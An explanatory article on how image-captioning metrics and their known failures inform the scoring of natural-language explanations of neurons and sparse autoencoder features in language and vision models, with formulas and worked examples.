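# What image captioning evaluation teaches about judging natural-language explanations of model features

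## How captions and feature explanations are written and graded

Image captioning is the task of producing a short text that describes a picture. Automated interpretability is a newer practice in which one model describes, in a sentence or two, which inputs activate a neuron or other small part of another model. Both produce far more text than people could check by hand, so researchers in both fields rely on automatic scores. Captioning researchers have spent over a decade developing such scores, finding their flaws and fixing them, while scoring explanations of language-model neurons on a large scale began only in 2023. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) name safety assessment, bias detection and model editing as possible uses of such explanations, and warn that an appealing but wrong explanation would damage all of them.

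### Captions and their metrics

A captioning model usually uses a visual encoder to turn the image into vectors (lists of numbers) and a language model to turn those vectors into a sentence. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) describe the progression from the recurrent networks of 2015 to multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. These newer models write captions that differ in length and detail from those of the older, specialised systems.

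The caption under test is the *candidate caption*. *Reference captions* are captions that people wrote for the same image, and many metrics use them as the standard of comparison. Other metrics need no references and compare the candidate with the image itself. The metrics fall into four broad families:

- Text overlap counts the words and word sequences that the candidate shares with the references (BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr), or compares the objects and relations the two mention (SPICE).
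- Embedding similarity turns the candidate and either the references or the image into vectors and measures how close the vectors lie (BERTScore, CLIPScore).
- Learned regression trains a model on human ratings of captions so that it predicts the rating a person would give (Polos).
- Model judges are large language models that receive a prompt asking for a rating, with the references at hand (CLAIR) or the image (FLEUR).

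Sarto and colleagues want a metric to reward captions that are fluent, true to the image and about its most important contents, with a sensible balance of detail and brevity. A caption can easily be true but incomplete. For example, "There is an animal" is true of many photographs but leaves out most of what they show.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position, high on some tokens and low on others. The 2023 work studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The part of each layer that researchers examined has 6,400 neurons, for a total of 307,200.

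Single neurons often make poor objects of description, because many of them are *polysemantic*: they activate in contexts that have little to do with one another. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active units drawn from a very large set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of such networks, give the basic form:

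$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the layer's list of activations and $h$ is a much longer list. The ReLU function sets every negative entry of $h$ to zero. From $h$ the SAE builds $\hat{x}$, its reconstruction of $x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

so the SAE pays for a bad reconstruction and also, at a rate set by $\lambda$, for the total activation in $h$. The cheapest solution leaves nearly all of $h$ at zero. In one SAE with 131,000 units, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model, a few dozen are active at a typical token.

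Each entry of $h$ is one SAE feature. Whether the number comes from a neuron or an SAE matters little for grading. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any scalar function of a network's inputs as a unit that a text can explain, and *feature* is a convenient word for all such units.

### From activations to an explanation

Most later work follows the pattern set by *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in detail. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. For every neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, listing each token with its activation value, and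 asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on excerpts that had not been used to write it. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The *explainer* is the model that writes explanations in this way, and the *scorer* is the model or person that grades them. In 2023 GPT-4 filled both roles. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published under the same title, reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Huang and colleagues put the number of neurons reaching 0.8 at about 1,700.

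Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied the same three steps to SAE features. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. One feature was active in excerpts such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". In their standard setup, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. It summarized this feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scorer then used that summary to sort a new mix of excerpts, including "We needed to go back to", into those that should activate the feature and those that should not.

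Studies differ in which excerpts they give the explainer and the scorer. Bills and colleagues gave the explainer the five excerpts with the highest activations, while Paulo and colleagues also drew from the whole range of activation strengths. Huang and colleagues report that the 2023 scores were based on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Whatever the mix, Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the scorer's excerpts be separate from the explainer's, because an explanation can fit only the examples it was based on.

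### Four ways to score an explanation

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, call scores of this kind the dominant means of judging how interpretable SAE features are. They compare four of them: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

| Score | What goes in | What the scorer does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The explanation and some texts | Predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token | Correlation with the real activations, from −1 to 1; chance is 0 |
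| Detection | The explanation and whole texts, some activating and some not | Labels each text 1 (activating) or 0 | Accuracy or AUC, from 0 to 1; chance is 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | The explanation and texts with some tokens marked, rightly or wrongly | Labels each text 1 if every marked token fits, otherwise 0 | Accuracy or AUC, from 0 to 1; chance is 0.5 |
| Purity | The explanation and texts from high and lower activation levels | Rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it fits | Average precision, from 0 to 1 |

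Simulation is the method of Bills and colleagues. If $s_i$ is the predicted activation at token $i$ and $a_i$ the real one, the score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(a_i-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}}$$

where a bar denotes the mean. Only the pattern of highs and lows counts, so predictions that are all half the true size lose nothing. The drawback is cost. At 2024 prices, and with Llama 70B as scorer, Paulo and colleagues put simulation at about 3,600 dollars per 100,000 features even in its cheaper form, against 588 for detection and 676 for fuzzing.

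Paulo and colleagues had another reason for introducing detection and fuzzing. An SAE feature is zero on almost all text, so predicting it mostly means predicting whether it is on or off, and an explanation should therefore work as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer gets five texts at a time and labels each one. For an explanation about the tight end position in American football, the right label is 1 for an excerpt about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about a defensive end at LSU. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, plus 100 non-activating ones, and reported the share of correct labels. van der Ben and colleagues instead report AUC, which has the same scale but is not interchangeable with that share. AUC is the chance that the scorer gives a randomly chosen activating text a higher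 value than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half.

In the 2024 experiments, explanations taken at random from other features had a median detection accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.74 for explanations from the standard pipeline. For a feature that responds to the word "buffer", an explainer shown only the top excerpts described things that separate or protect, and its explanation scored 0.74. When shown excerpts from the whole distribution, the explainer also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the explanation scored 0.93.

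Fuzzing applies the same test to individual tokens. A partly correct marking counts as wrong, so if the excerpt about the LSU player has "defensive" and "to the" marked, the label for the tight end explanation is 0. Detection and fuzzing scores can differ sharply. One feature in the 2024 study had the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a note on formal tone. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is needed" plainly matches, but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in all kinds of text and the explanation is vague about the context.

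Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework of four measures for comparing features with their descriptions. Its scorer never predicts an activation. It rates how clearly each text expresses the description: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly. The procedure throws out the 1s, which leaves texts that fit and texts that do not, and then ranks them by the feature's real activation, strongest first. Average precision summarises how far the fitting texts crowd towards the top:

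$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

At each cut-off $j$ in the ranking, $p_j$ is the share of texts above the cut-off that fit, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting texts that lie above it. Suppose five texts are ranked from highest to lowest activation, and the first, second and fourth fit. Each fitting text adds one third of $p_j$ to the sum, and $p_j$ at those places is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the purity is 11/12, or about 0.92. It is below 1 because an unrelated text has a higher activation than the last fitting one. A random ranking scores roughly the share of fitting texts in the sample, so a purity of 0.5 can be well above chance or no better than chance, depending on that share.

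### One image against every possible input

A caption answers to one image, and anyone who can see the image can check it. An explanation has no single object to answer to. Huang and colleagues spell out the claim it makes. Write $a(q)$ for the feature's activation on input $q$, and $[\![E]\!]$ for the set of inputs that fit explanation $E$. Then, for every $q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad q \in [\![E]\!]$$

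That set is infinite, so any test uses a sample, and the result depends on which sample is used. The set's boundaries are also uncertain because natural language is ambiguous. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues decided that it does, and remark that explanations often need further explanation.

This is a demanding reading, and not quite the one behind the first scores. OpenAI glossed a score of 0.8 as meaning that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", according to GPT-4, which leaves weaker activations out of it. An explanation could pass on those terms and fail on the strict ones. Still, someone who finds "years between 2000 and 2003" beside a neuron will probably expect it to be active on "2001" and inactive on "pizza", and that expectation is the strict claim. (Natural language autoencoders,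 pairs of models that turn one activation into text and the text back into an activation, are closer to captioning in this respect, since each text describes a single case.)

Captions usually come with references, but features rarely do. In MILAN, an earlier project on vision models, crowd workers described neurons after looking at the images that activated them most, and the researchers compared machine descriptions with the workers'. Lee and colleagues treated GPT-4's explanations of high-scoring neurons as stand-in references. They also used 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that Bills and colleagues had built by hand around a known answer. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that the approach can be extended much further. It assumes that each feature has one correct description and that someone can find it. They think many real neurons have no such description, either because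 the neurons respond to several unrelated things or because they track something that has no name, such as a graphical pattern.

Features have no reference explanations, but a researcher can run any text through the network and measure the feature's activation. Captioning has no comparable way to measure how well a sentence suits a photograph. For features, a judge, normally a language model, must still decide whether each text fits the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost all published evaluations reduce to a list of measured activations, a list of judgements of fit, and a formula that compares them. The formula is correlation in simulation, accuracy in detection, and average precision in purity.

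### Precision and recall, twice over

Both fields use the words *precision* and *recall*, but for different things. In captioning, they usually concern the contents of a text. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the references. ROUGE emphasises recall, the share of the references' word sequences that also occur in the candidate. Newer metrics apply both ideas to meaning, checking for wrong words and for image regions that the caption omits.

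For features the two words concern inputs. Huang and colleagues, and Oikarinen and colleagues in their main text, define them as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and activate}}{\text{inputs that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and activate}}{\text{inputs that activate}}$$

Even within interpretability, papers differ on which measure they call precision and which recall. The definitions above treat the explanation as a prediction and the activation as the truth. One can equally treat the feature as a detector for the concept in the explanation, which swaps precision and recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. Puri and colleagues take this second view, so the $p_j$ in their purity formula, the share of strongly activating texts that fit the explanation, is recall under the definitions above.

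Giving the two text-based measures their own names avoids the confusion. *Claim accuracy* is the share of a text's statements that are true, and *coverage* is the share of what matters that the text mentions. *Precision* and *recall* can then refer only to inputs.

Suppose a photograph of a dog and a cat is captioned "a dog and a horse." Claim accuracy is 1/2 because one of the caption's two claims is true, and coverage is 1/2 because the caption mentions one of the two animals in the picture. Now suppose a feature activates on pictures of dogs and cats, and its explanation is "dogs and horses." In a test on 20 photographs with one subject each (6 dogs, 2 cats, 4 horses and 8 landscapes), the feature is active on 8 and the explanation fits 10. The 6 photographs of dogs are in both groups.

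| Term | What it is a share of | Value for "dogs and horses" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy | The text's statements (dogs, horses) that are true | 1/2 |
| Coverage | The things that matter (dogs, cats) that the text mentions | 1/2 |
| Precision | The inputs the explanation fits that activate the feature | 6/10 |
| Recall | The inputs activating the feature that the explanation fits | 6/8 |

Replacing the 8 landscapes with 8 more horses lowers precision from 0.6 to 0.33, because the explanation now fits 18 photographs and still only 6 of them activate the feature. The other three values don't change.

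## Scoring against human-written references

The oldest captioning metrics measure how closely a candidate resembles its references. Resemblance is a proxy for quality, and the two can differ. In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) distinguish captions that look human from captions that people like, and note that people choosing between two captions often favour the longer one. In 2022 researchers began to score descriptions of neurons in the same way, and a failure already known from captioning soon appeared there.

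### How the metrics compare two texts

Suppose a photograph has one reference caption, "a woman is playing the cello", and two candidates. "A man is playing" gets the person wrong and leaves out the cello. "A woman with a cello" is correct.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts *n-grams*, which are sequences of $n$ words in a row. For each length $n$, its precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the candidate},\ \text{highest count of } g \text{ in any reference}\big)}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in the candidate}}$$

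The sums run over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the candidate. The minimum keeps a candidate from gaining by repeating a word. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions up to length $N$, usually 4, and multiplies it by a penalty for brevity:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1-\ell_{\text{ref}}/\ell_{\text{cand}}}\big)\cdot (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

where $\ell$ is the length in words. Take $N=2$. "A man is playing" shares three of its four words with the reference and one of its three word pairs ("is playing"), so the geometric mean is $\sqrt{3/4 \cdot 1/3} = 0.5$. The candidate has four words and the reference six, so the penalty is $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ and the score is 0.30. "A woman with a cello" has a $p_1$ of 3/5, because its second "a" has no partner in the reference, and a $p_2$ of 1/4. With a penalty of 0.82 its score is 0.32. BLEU hardly separates the wrong caption from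 the right one. (With $N=4$ both would score zero, since neither shares three words in a row with the reference. Published BLEU scores mostly escape this by pooling the counts over a whole test set.)

METEOR matches individual words between the two texts, counting synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. It weights recall more heavily than precision and lowers the score when the matched words are scattered. With several references, it uses the one that gives the best score. For "a man is playing", it matches three of the reference's six words, in two pieces ("a" and "is playing"). ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, which here is "a … is playing".

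CIDEr was designed for captions. It gives each n-gram a weight according to its rarity, a scheme known as TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency). If $N_{\text{img}}$ images have references and an n-gram occurs in the references of $d$ of them, its weight is $\log(N_{\text{img}}/d)$. Each text becomes a list $\Phi^n$ with one entry per n-gram, the n-gram's count times its weight. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, write the score for a candidate $c$ and a reference $r$ as the cosine between the two lists, averaged over four lengths:

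$$\text{CIDEr}(c,r) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\Phi^n(c)\cdot\Phi^n(r)}{\lVert\Phi^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert\Phi^n(r)\rVert}$$

With several references, CIDEr averages the result over them. Published scores are usually ten times larger, so the maximum is 10.

This example uses single words and a hypothetical set of 1,000 images. "A", "is", "the" and "with" occur in the references of every image, "man", "woman" and "playing" in those of 100, and "cello" in those of one. With base-10 logarithms, the weights for these three groups are 0, 1 and 3. The reference's nonzero entries are woman 1, playing 1 and cello 3. "A man is playing" has man 1 and playing 1, so its cosine with the reference is $1/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{11}) = 0.21$. "A woman with a cello" has woman 1 and cello 3, which gives $10/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{11}) = 0.95$. The two captions had similar BLEU scores, but their cosines differ widely, mostly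 because of "cello".

SPICE ignores word order. A parser turns each text into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, and SPICE computes the F1 score between the two graphs, which combines precision and recall. If the parser finds "woman", "cello" and one relation between them in both the reference and the correct candidate, but only the two objects match, the score is 0.67. The wrong candidate scores zero. Parsing errors directly affect the score.

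BERTScore replaces word matching with vectors from BERT, a language model that gives each token a vector that depends on its context. Write $x_i$ for the candidate's token vectors and $y_j$ for the reference's. Then

$$P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i,y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i,y_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, so "cello" and "violin" earn partial credit. Raw scores cluster near the top of the scale, and the software can rescale them to spread them out. Comparing a score of 0.85 in one paper with 0.38 in another may therefore not show which system did better.

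Wang and Chan tried the metrics on a single reference, "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". The false caption "a group of people are watching TV" scored 0.43 on SPICE, while a caption about a couple of boys playing soccer on the same field scored 0.33 and "some guys are playing football on a grassy ground" scored 0.13. On CIDEr, divided by ten, the false caption scored 0.07 and each of the five correct rewordings scored at least 0.26. The rewordings averaged only 0.47 on CIDEr even though they kept the meaning, but this is only one example.

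### Human captions, wrong words and one fixed sentence

*Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) tests these metrics in three ways. Most of its captioning experiments used the usual 5,000-image test set from COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each.

The first test scored one human caption per image against the other four, and repeated this for each of the five sets of human captions. It then scored a 2018 captioning model the same way, against four references at a time. The model scored higher than the human captions on every metric. Its BLEU was 30.3 and its CIDEr 1.05, compared with 19.5 and 0.88 for the human captions.

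The second test treated the first set of human captions as a system's output and damaged those captions. The third test used a single sentence as the caption for every image.

| Captions scored, COCO | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, average of five sets | 19.5 | 24.2 | 0.88 | 46.7 | 0.55 |
| Captioning model from 2018 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 1.05 | 53.0 | 0.61 |
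| First human set, intact | 19.96 | 24.41 | 0.896 | 47.4 | 0.551 |
| Same, every "woman" changed to "man" | 19.63 | 24.15 | 0.889 | 47.0 | 0.549 |
| Same, every "a" blanked out | 9.20 | 20.03 | 0.490 | 34.8 | 0.480 |
| Same, as many random content words blanked out | 13.63 | 19.58 | 0.500 | 41.7 | 0.413 |
| "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", for every image | 9.1 | 10.5 | 0.07 | 34.8 | 0.373 |

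Changing every "woman" to "man" makes a caption false wherever a woman appears, yet it lowered BLEU by only a third of a point and CIDEr by 0.007. The drops were small partly because "woman" is about one word in 185, so most captions did not change, and the scores are averaged over all of them. But researchers compare systems by these averages, so a model that always made this mistake would score almost as well as one that never did. Blanking out every word that is rare in the training captions lowered BLEU even less, by 0.16.

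Removing articles such as "a" makes a caption clumsy but leaves it informative, whereas removing its content words may make it useless. Removing the articles nevertheless lowered BLEU and ROUGE-L scores more than removing the content words did. METEOR and BERTScore fell more when the content words were removed, which supports matching captions to references by meaning.

Caglayan and colleagues found the fixed sentence by searching the training captions for the one with the highest BLEU on the test set. On COCO, the pizza sentence scored well below the 2018 model, which got 34.4 on BLEU and 1.06 on CIDEr against all five references. Fixed sentences did better against real systems on other collections. On MSVD, a set of short videos with up to 41 captions each, "A man is playing" scored 23.4 on METEOR, against 24.3 for a real system from 2015. Its BLEU was 30.6, against 47.9 for the best system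 of 2019. On Japanese captions of COCO images, one sentence about a person skiing scored 16.3 BLEU, against 12.7 for a system that translated English captions. Having many references helps a fixed sentence, because BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if any one of them contains it.

CIDEr gave the fixed sentences between 0.05 and 0.15 on every captioning collection because it weights n-grams by rarity. A sentence used for thousands of images can score often only through n-grams that occur in many images' references, and those have weights near zero. With 5,000 images and natural logarithms, a word found in half of them weighs 0.7 and a word found in one weighs 8.5. The fixed sentence could include the rare word, but that word would match only one of the 5,000 images. Each reference also has its own rare words, which lengthen its vector and lower the cosine similarity. BERTScore in its usual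 form has no such weighting. On a set of videos, it gave "A man is working out in front of a group of people" 0.500 and a trained baseline 0.605.

Rarity weighting gives only limited protection. The search maximised BLEU, and Caglayan and colleagues point out that a search on another metric could find different sentences, so a fixed sentence could score above 0.07 on CIDEr. The weighting guards against captions that fit any image, but much less against common words in the wrong place, and it did nothing about "man" and "woman".

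All the captioning systems in these tests date from 2019 or earlier. The scoring formulas have not changed since, but the multimodal models that now write captions may score lower. Their captions are often longer and more detailed than the references, and every correct detail that no annotator mentioned counts as an unmatched n-gram.

### The price of consensus

Human captions score lower than machine captions partly because people notice different things. In Wang and Chan's example, one annotator describes a zebra near a tree in a grass field, while another leaves out the tree but mentions that the grass is lush and dry.

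Averaging over references can lower a caption's score for including a correct detail that most annotators left out. Suppose four references contain the words "zebra" and "grass" and a fifth also contains "tree", all with equal weight. A candidate with only "zebra" and "grass" has a cosine of 1 with four references and 0.82 with the fifth, for an average of 0.96. If the candidate correctly adds "tree", its cosine rises to 1 with the fifth reference but falls to 0.82 with the other four, and the average drops to 0.85, so the best strategy is to write what most annotators wrote.

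Wang and Chan measured the effect by generating ten captions for each image and computing the CIDEr score between every pair. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting $m \times m$ table they define

$$\text{diversity} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest. Ten identical captions give 0, and ten captions with nothing in common give 1. They found that models trained to maximise CIDEr had low diversity, and that a large gap to human captions remained. Mixing the CIDEr reward with ordinary training on human captions let them trade one against the other. (Training on CIDEr also affects how often captions mention things that are not there, a separate problem.)

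CIDEr's weights favour specific words over generic ones, but its averaging across references favours details that everybody mentions over those that only one person saw. A caption therefore scores best when it uses specific words for details that most people would mention.

### Neuron description as captioning

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) applied this way of scoring to interpretability almost unchanged. For their MILAN system, they adapted a 2015 captioning model to describe a set of image regions instead of one image, and added a term that favours informative descriptions. To train and test it, they built MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset covering about 20,000 units from seven vision models. For each unit, they selected the 15 images with the highest activation and highlighted the regions where the unit was most active.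 Three people each wrote one sentence about what the regions showed, typically in about 30 seconds.

Hernandez et al. trained MILAN on all the networks but one, had it describe the units of the remaining network, and used BERTScore to compare its descriptions with the human ones. They also compared the annotators' descriptions with one another.

| Network left out of training | MILAN against annotators | Same model without the added term | Annotators against one another |
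|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, trained on Places365 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, trained on ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, trained on Places365 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

In the last column, MILAN agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other, which repeats the awkward result from COCO. The comparison is less controlled than the one on COCO, where human and machine captions were scored against the same number of references. The MILAN paper does not state how many references went into each score, and a description is more likely to match one of three references than one of two. Still, the low human scores are plausible. For one ResNet152 unit, the three annotators wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", and no single description can closely resemble all three.

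MILAN's descriptions also look like the product of consensus. Across the tests on new networks and tasks, they averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators' descriptions, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with the annotators' 4,600.

Even perfect agreement would establish little about the unit. The annotators' descriptions and MILAN's were based on the same 15 images, so a high score means that MILAN's description resembles what a person would write about those images. If the unit also responds more weakly to something else, neither description could reflect that. No one checked whether new images that fit the description would activate the unit. A caption annotator sees the whole object being described, whereas the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS are guesses from a small and extreme sample, much like the first, too narrow explanation of the "buffer" feature.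 Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check on the trained models and say that it is no direct evidence of usefulness, which they look for in applications such as deleting neurons that respond to misleading text in images.

Later work still used the scores to rank systems. In *DeViL*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that translates a vision model's activations into a prompt for a language model, and tested it on MILANNOTATIONS. Averaged over 13 ways of splitting the data, DeViL almost tied on BERTScore with ClipCap, an ordinary lightweight captioning model trained on the same data (0.382 to 0.381), while MILAN scored 0.362. But DeViL clearly beat ClipCap on CIDEr (0.34 to 0.25) and BLEU (6.3 to 4.0). Scialom and Hill (2021) had already warned in *BEAMetrics* that researchers tend to take a metric that worked on one task and use it on another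 where nobody has checked it. BERTScore, for example, did well in machine translation but poorly on summaries.

### One word for every neuron

The obvious check, borrowed from captioning, is to give every neuron the same description and see what it scores. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* while testing their system, Describe-and-Dissect. They picked 103 ResNet152 neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar, which should have made the references better than average. They then gave all 103 neurons the same description, "depictions".

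| Description | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "Depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Annotators against one another | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

The CLIP and MPNet models each turn a whole text into one vector, and the similarity is the cosine between two such vectors. Overall, the constant label "depictions" beat all three real methods on all three measures. Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher than the constant label on CLIP similarity and BERTScore in the network's last block, but did not beat it anywhere else. Among the real methods, Describe-and-Dissect ranked last on MPNet similarity and first on the other two measures.

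This is a harsher result than the one on COCO, where the fixed sentence scored far below a real system. The way similarities are averaged helps explain it. If a candidate's vector is $x$ and the references' vectors are $y_1, \dots, y_k$, all of length 1, the mean similarity is $x \cdot \bar{y}$, where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the references. This mean is the sum of a part that all neurons' references share and a part specific to this neuron. A generic word can point along the shared part and so gain similarity on every neuron. A specific description can gain more only by matching the neuron-specific part, which is small and hard to match when three annotators' descriptions vary as widely as "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes".

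Bai and colleagues blame the data and conclude that MILANNOTATIONS cannot serve as ground truth. The choice of metric is probably also a problem, because none of their three measures weights words by rarity. CIDEr does, and it would give the constant label "depictions" a score of zero wherever the annotators did not use the word, though a search like the one on COCO might find a better constant label, such as a common phrase about animals or colours. Dani and colleagues reported CIDEr on this data but did not score a constant label, and nobody else seems to have published that comparison. Rarity weighting would not fix the disagreement among annotators, because when three references share no words, even an excellent description can match only one of them.

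A more reliable fix is to use neurons whose role is known in advance. The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron per class, and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) scored descriptions of those neurons against the class names. In a scene classifier, its method found the right name for 58% of the 267 neurons that could be tested, against 44% for an older method. Bai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. Describe-and-Dissect beat MILAN there by 0.459 to 0.279 on MPNet similarity, the measure on which it had previously lost to MILAN. Giving every neuron the same label should score badly on this test, because each neuron has a different name, but Bai and colleagues do not report that baseline. The drawback is that hidden neurons and SAE features come without names, and a method that does well on "school bus" may do badly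 on a partial pattern in a middle layer.

### References written by a model

For features of language models, the references are now usually machine-written. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to explain an SAE feature without seeing any text that activates it. Instead, they added the feature's direction, its column of the matrix $W_D$, to the model's activations. The training targets and test references come from Neuronpedia, a public site where language models have explained features from the excerpts that activate them most.

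Before using these explanations, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 at random. For 155 features, the top excerpts had no coherent pattern. The explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct reference. They therefore used a language model to filter the pairs of excerpts and explanations, keeping those where the excerpts were consistent and the explanation was specific and matched them.

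Filtering removes the worst references but doesn't fix the other limitation of MILANNOTATIONS, which is that everything depends on top-activating examples. It also selects the features that are easiest to describe, so we can learn little about a typical feature from the scores. Some references are still vaguer than the explanations they are used to score. For a feature active on the word "mere", Neuronpedia has "just a basic descriptor", while the trained model wrote "mere followed by a qualifier".

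The score, Reference Agreement, is the share of features for which a judge model rates the two explanations as matching. With the largest model and 48,000 training pairs, it was 52.3% on features that met the training standard, 56.1% on a stricter selection, and 80.5% on a strict selection from the low-numbered features, which the SAE's training method prioritises. The judge's instructions are generous, since synonyms count as matches, and so does any explanation that is a subset or superset of the reference or has a strong direct association with it. Taken literally, "words and phrases" would match nearly every reference on the site because it is a superset of them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness.

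Scoring the same fixed explanation against every reference would show how much this generosity raises scores, but they do not report that test. They do report that the untrained Gemma model scored between 1.2% and 2.5%, so the judge does not accept just any explanation. But an untrained model that misses the point does not show how the judge would score a sentence chosen to match as many references as possible.

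They came closer in another experiment, where they trained and tested a version that added the feature's direction at a twentieth of the usual strength. Agreement on the low-numbered features was still 44.5%, compared with 16.2% on the strict selection from the whole SAE. Perhaps the weak signal was enough for many of these features, or perhaps the model had learned which explanations are common among them. A run with the strength set to zero would distinguish these possibilities, because the model would have to give every feature the same answer. The search that Caglayan and colleagues ran would take even less compute. It would score each explanation in the training set as the answer for every test feature and report the best.

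## Feature explanations that are too broad or too narrow

An explanation of a feature can be true but too broad, like the caption "There is an animal". It can also be too narrow, naming only part of what the feature responds to. Comparing an explanation with reference texts is a poor way to detect either fault. Measured activations can reveal both if the scoring formula and the test inputs are right, but in many published evaluations they are not.

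### A neuron that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right explanation is "pet". They compare "pet" with "dog", "cat" and "animal" on recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

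| Explanation | Pictures it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| "cat" | 1 | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| "pet" | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| "animal" | 6 | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, because recall is calculated only from the pictures that activate the neuron, which excludes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Any explanation that covers all the pets gets the same recall, even "things". "Pet" and "dog" both have a precision of 1, because precision is calculated only from the pictures that fit the explanation. Both dogs activate the neuron, and leaving out the cat does not lower the score. IoU counts both kinds of error, so only "pet" scores 1. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU, since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

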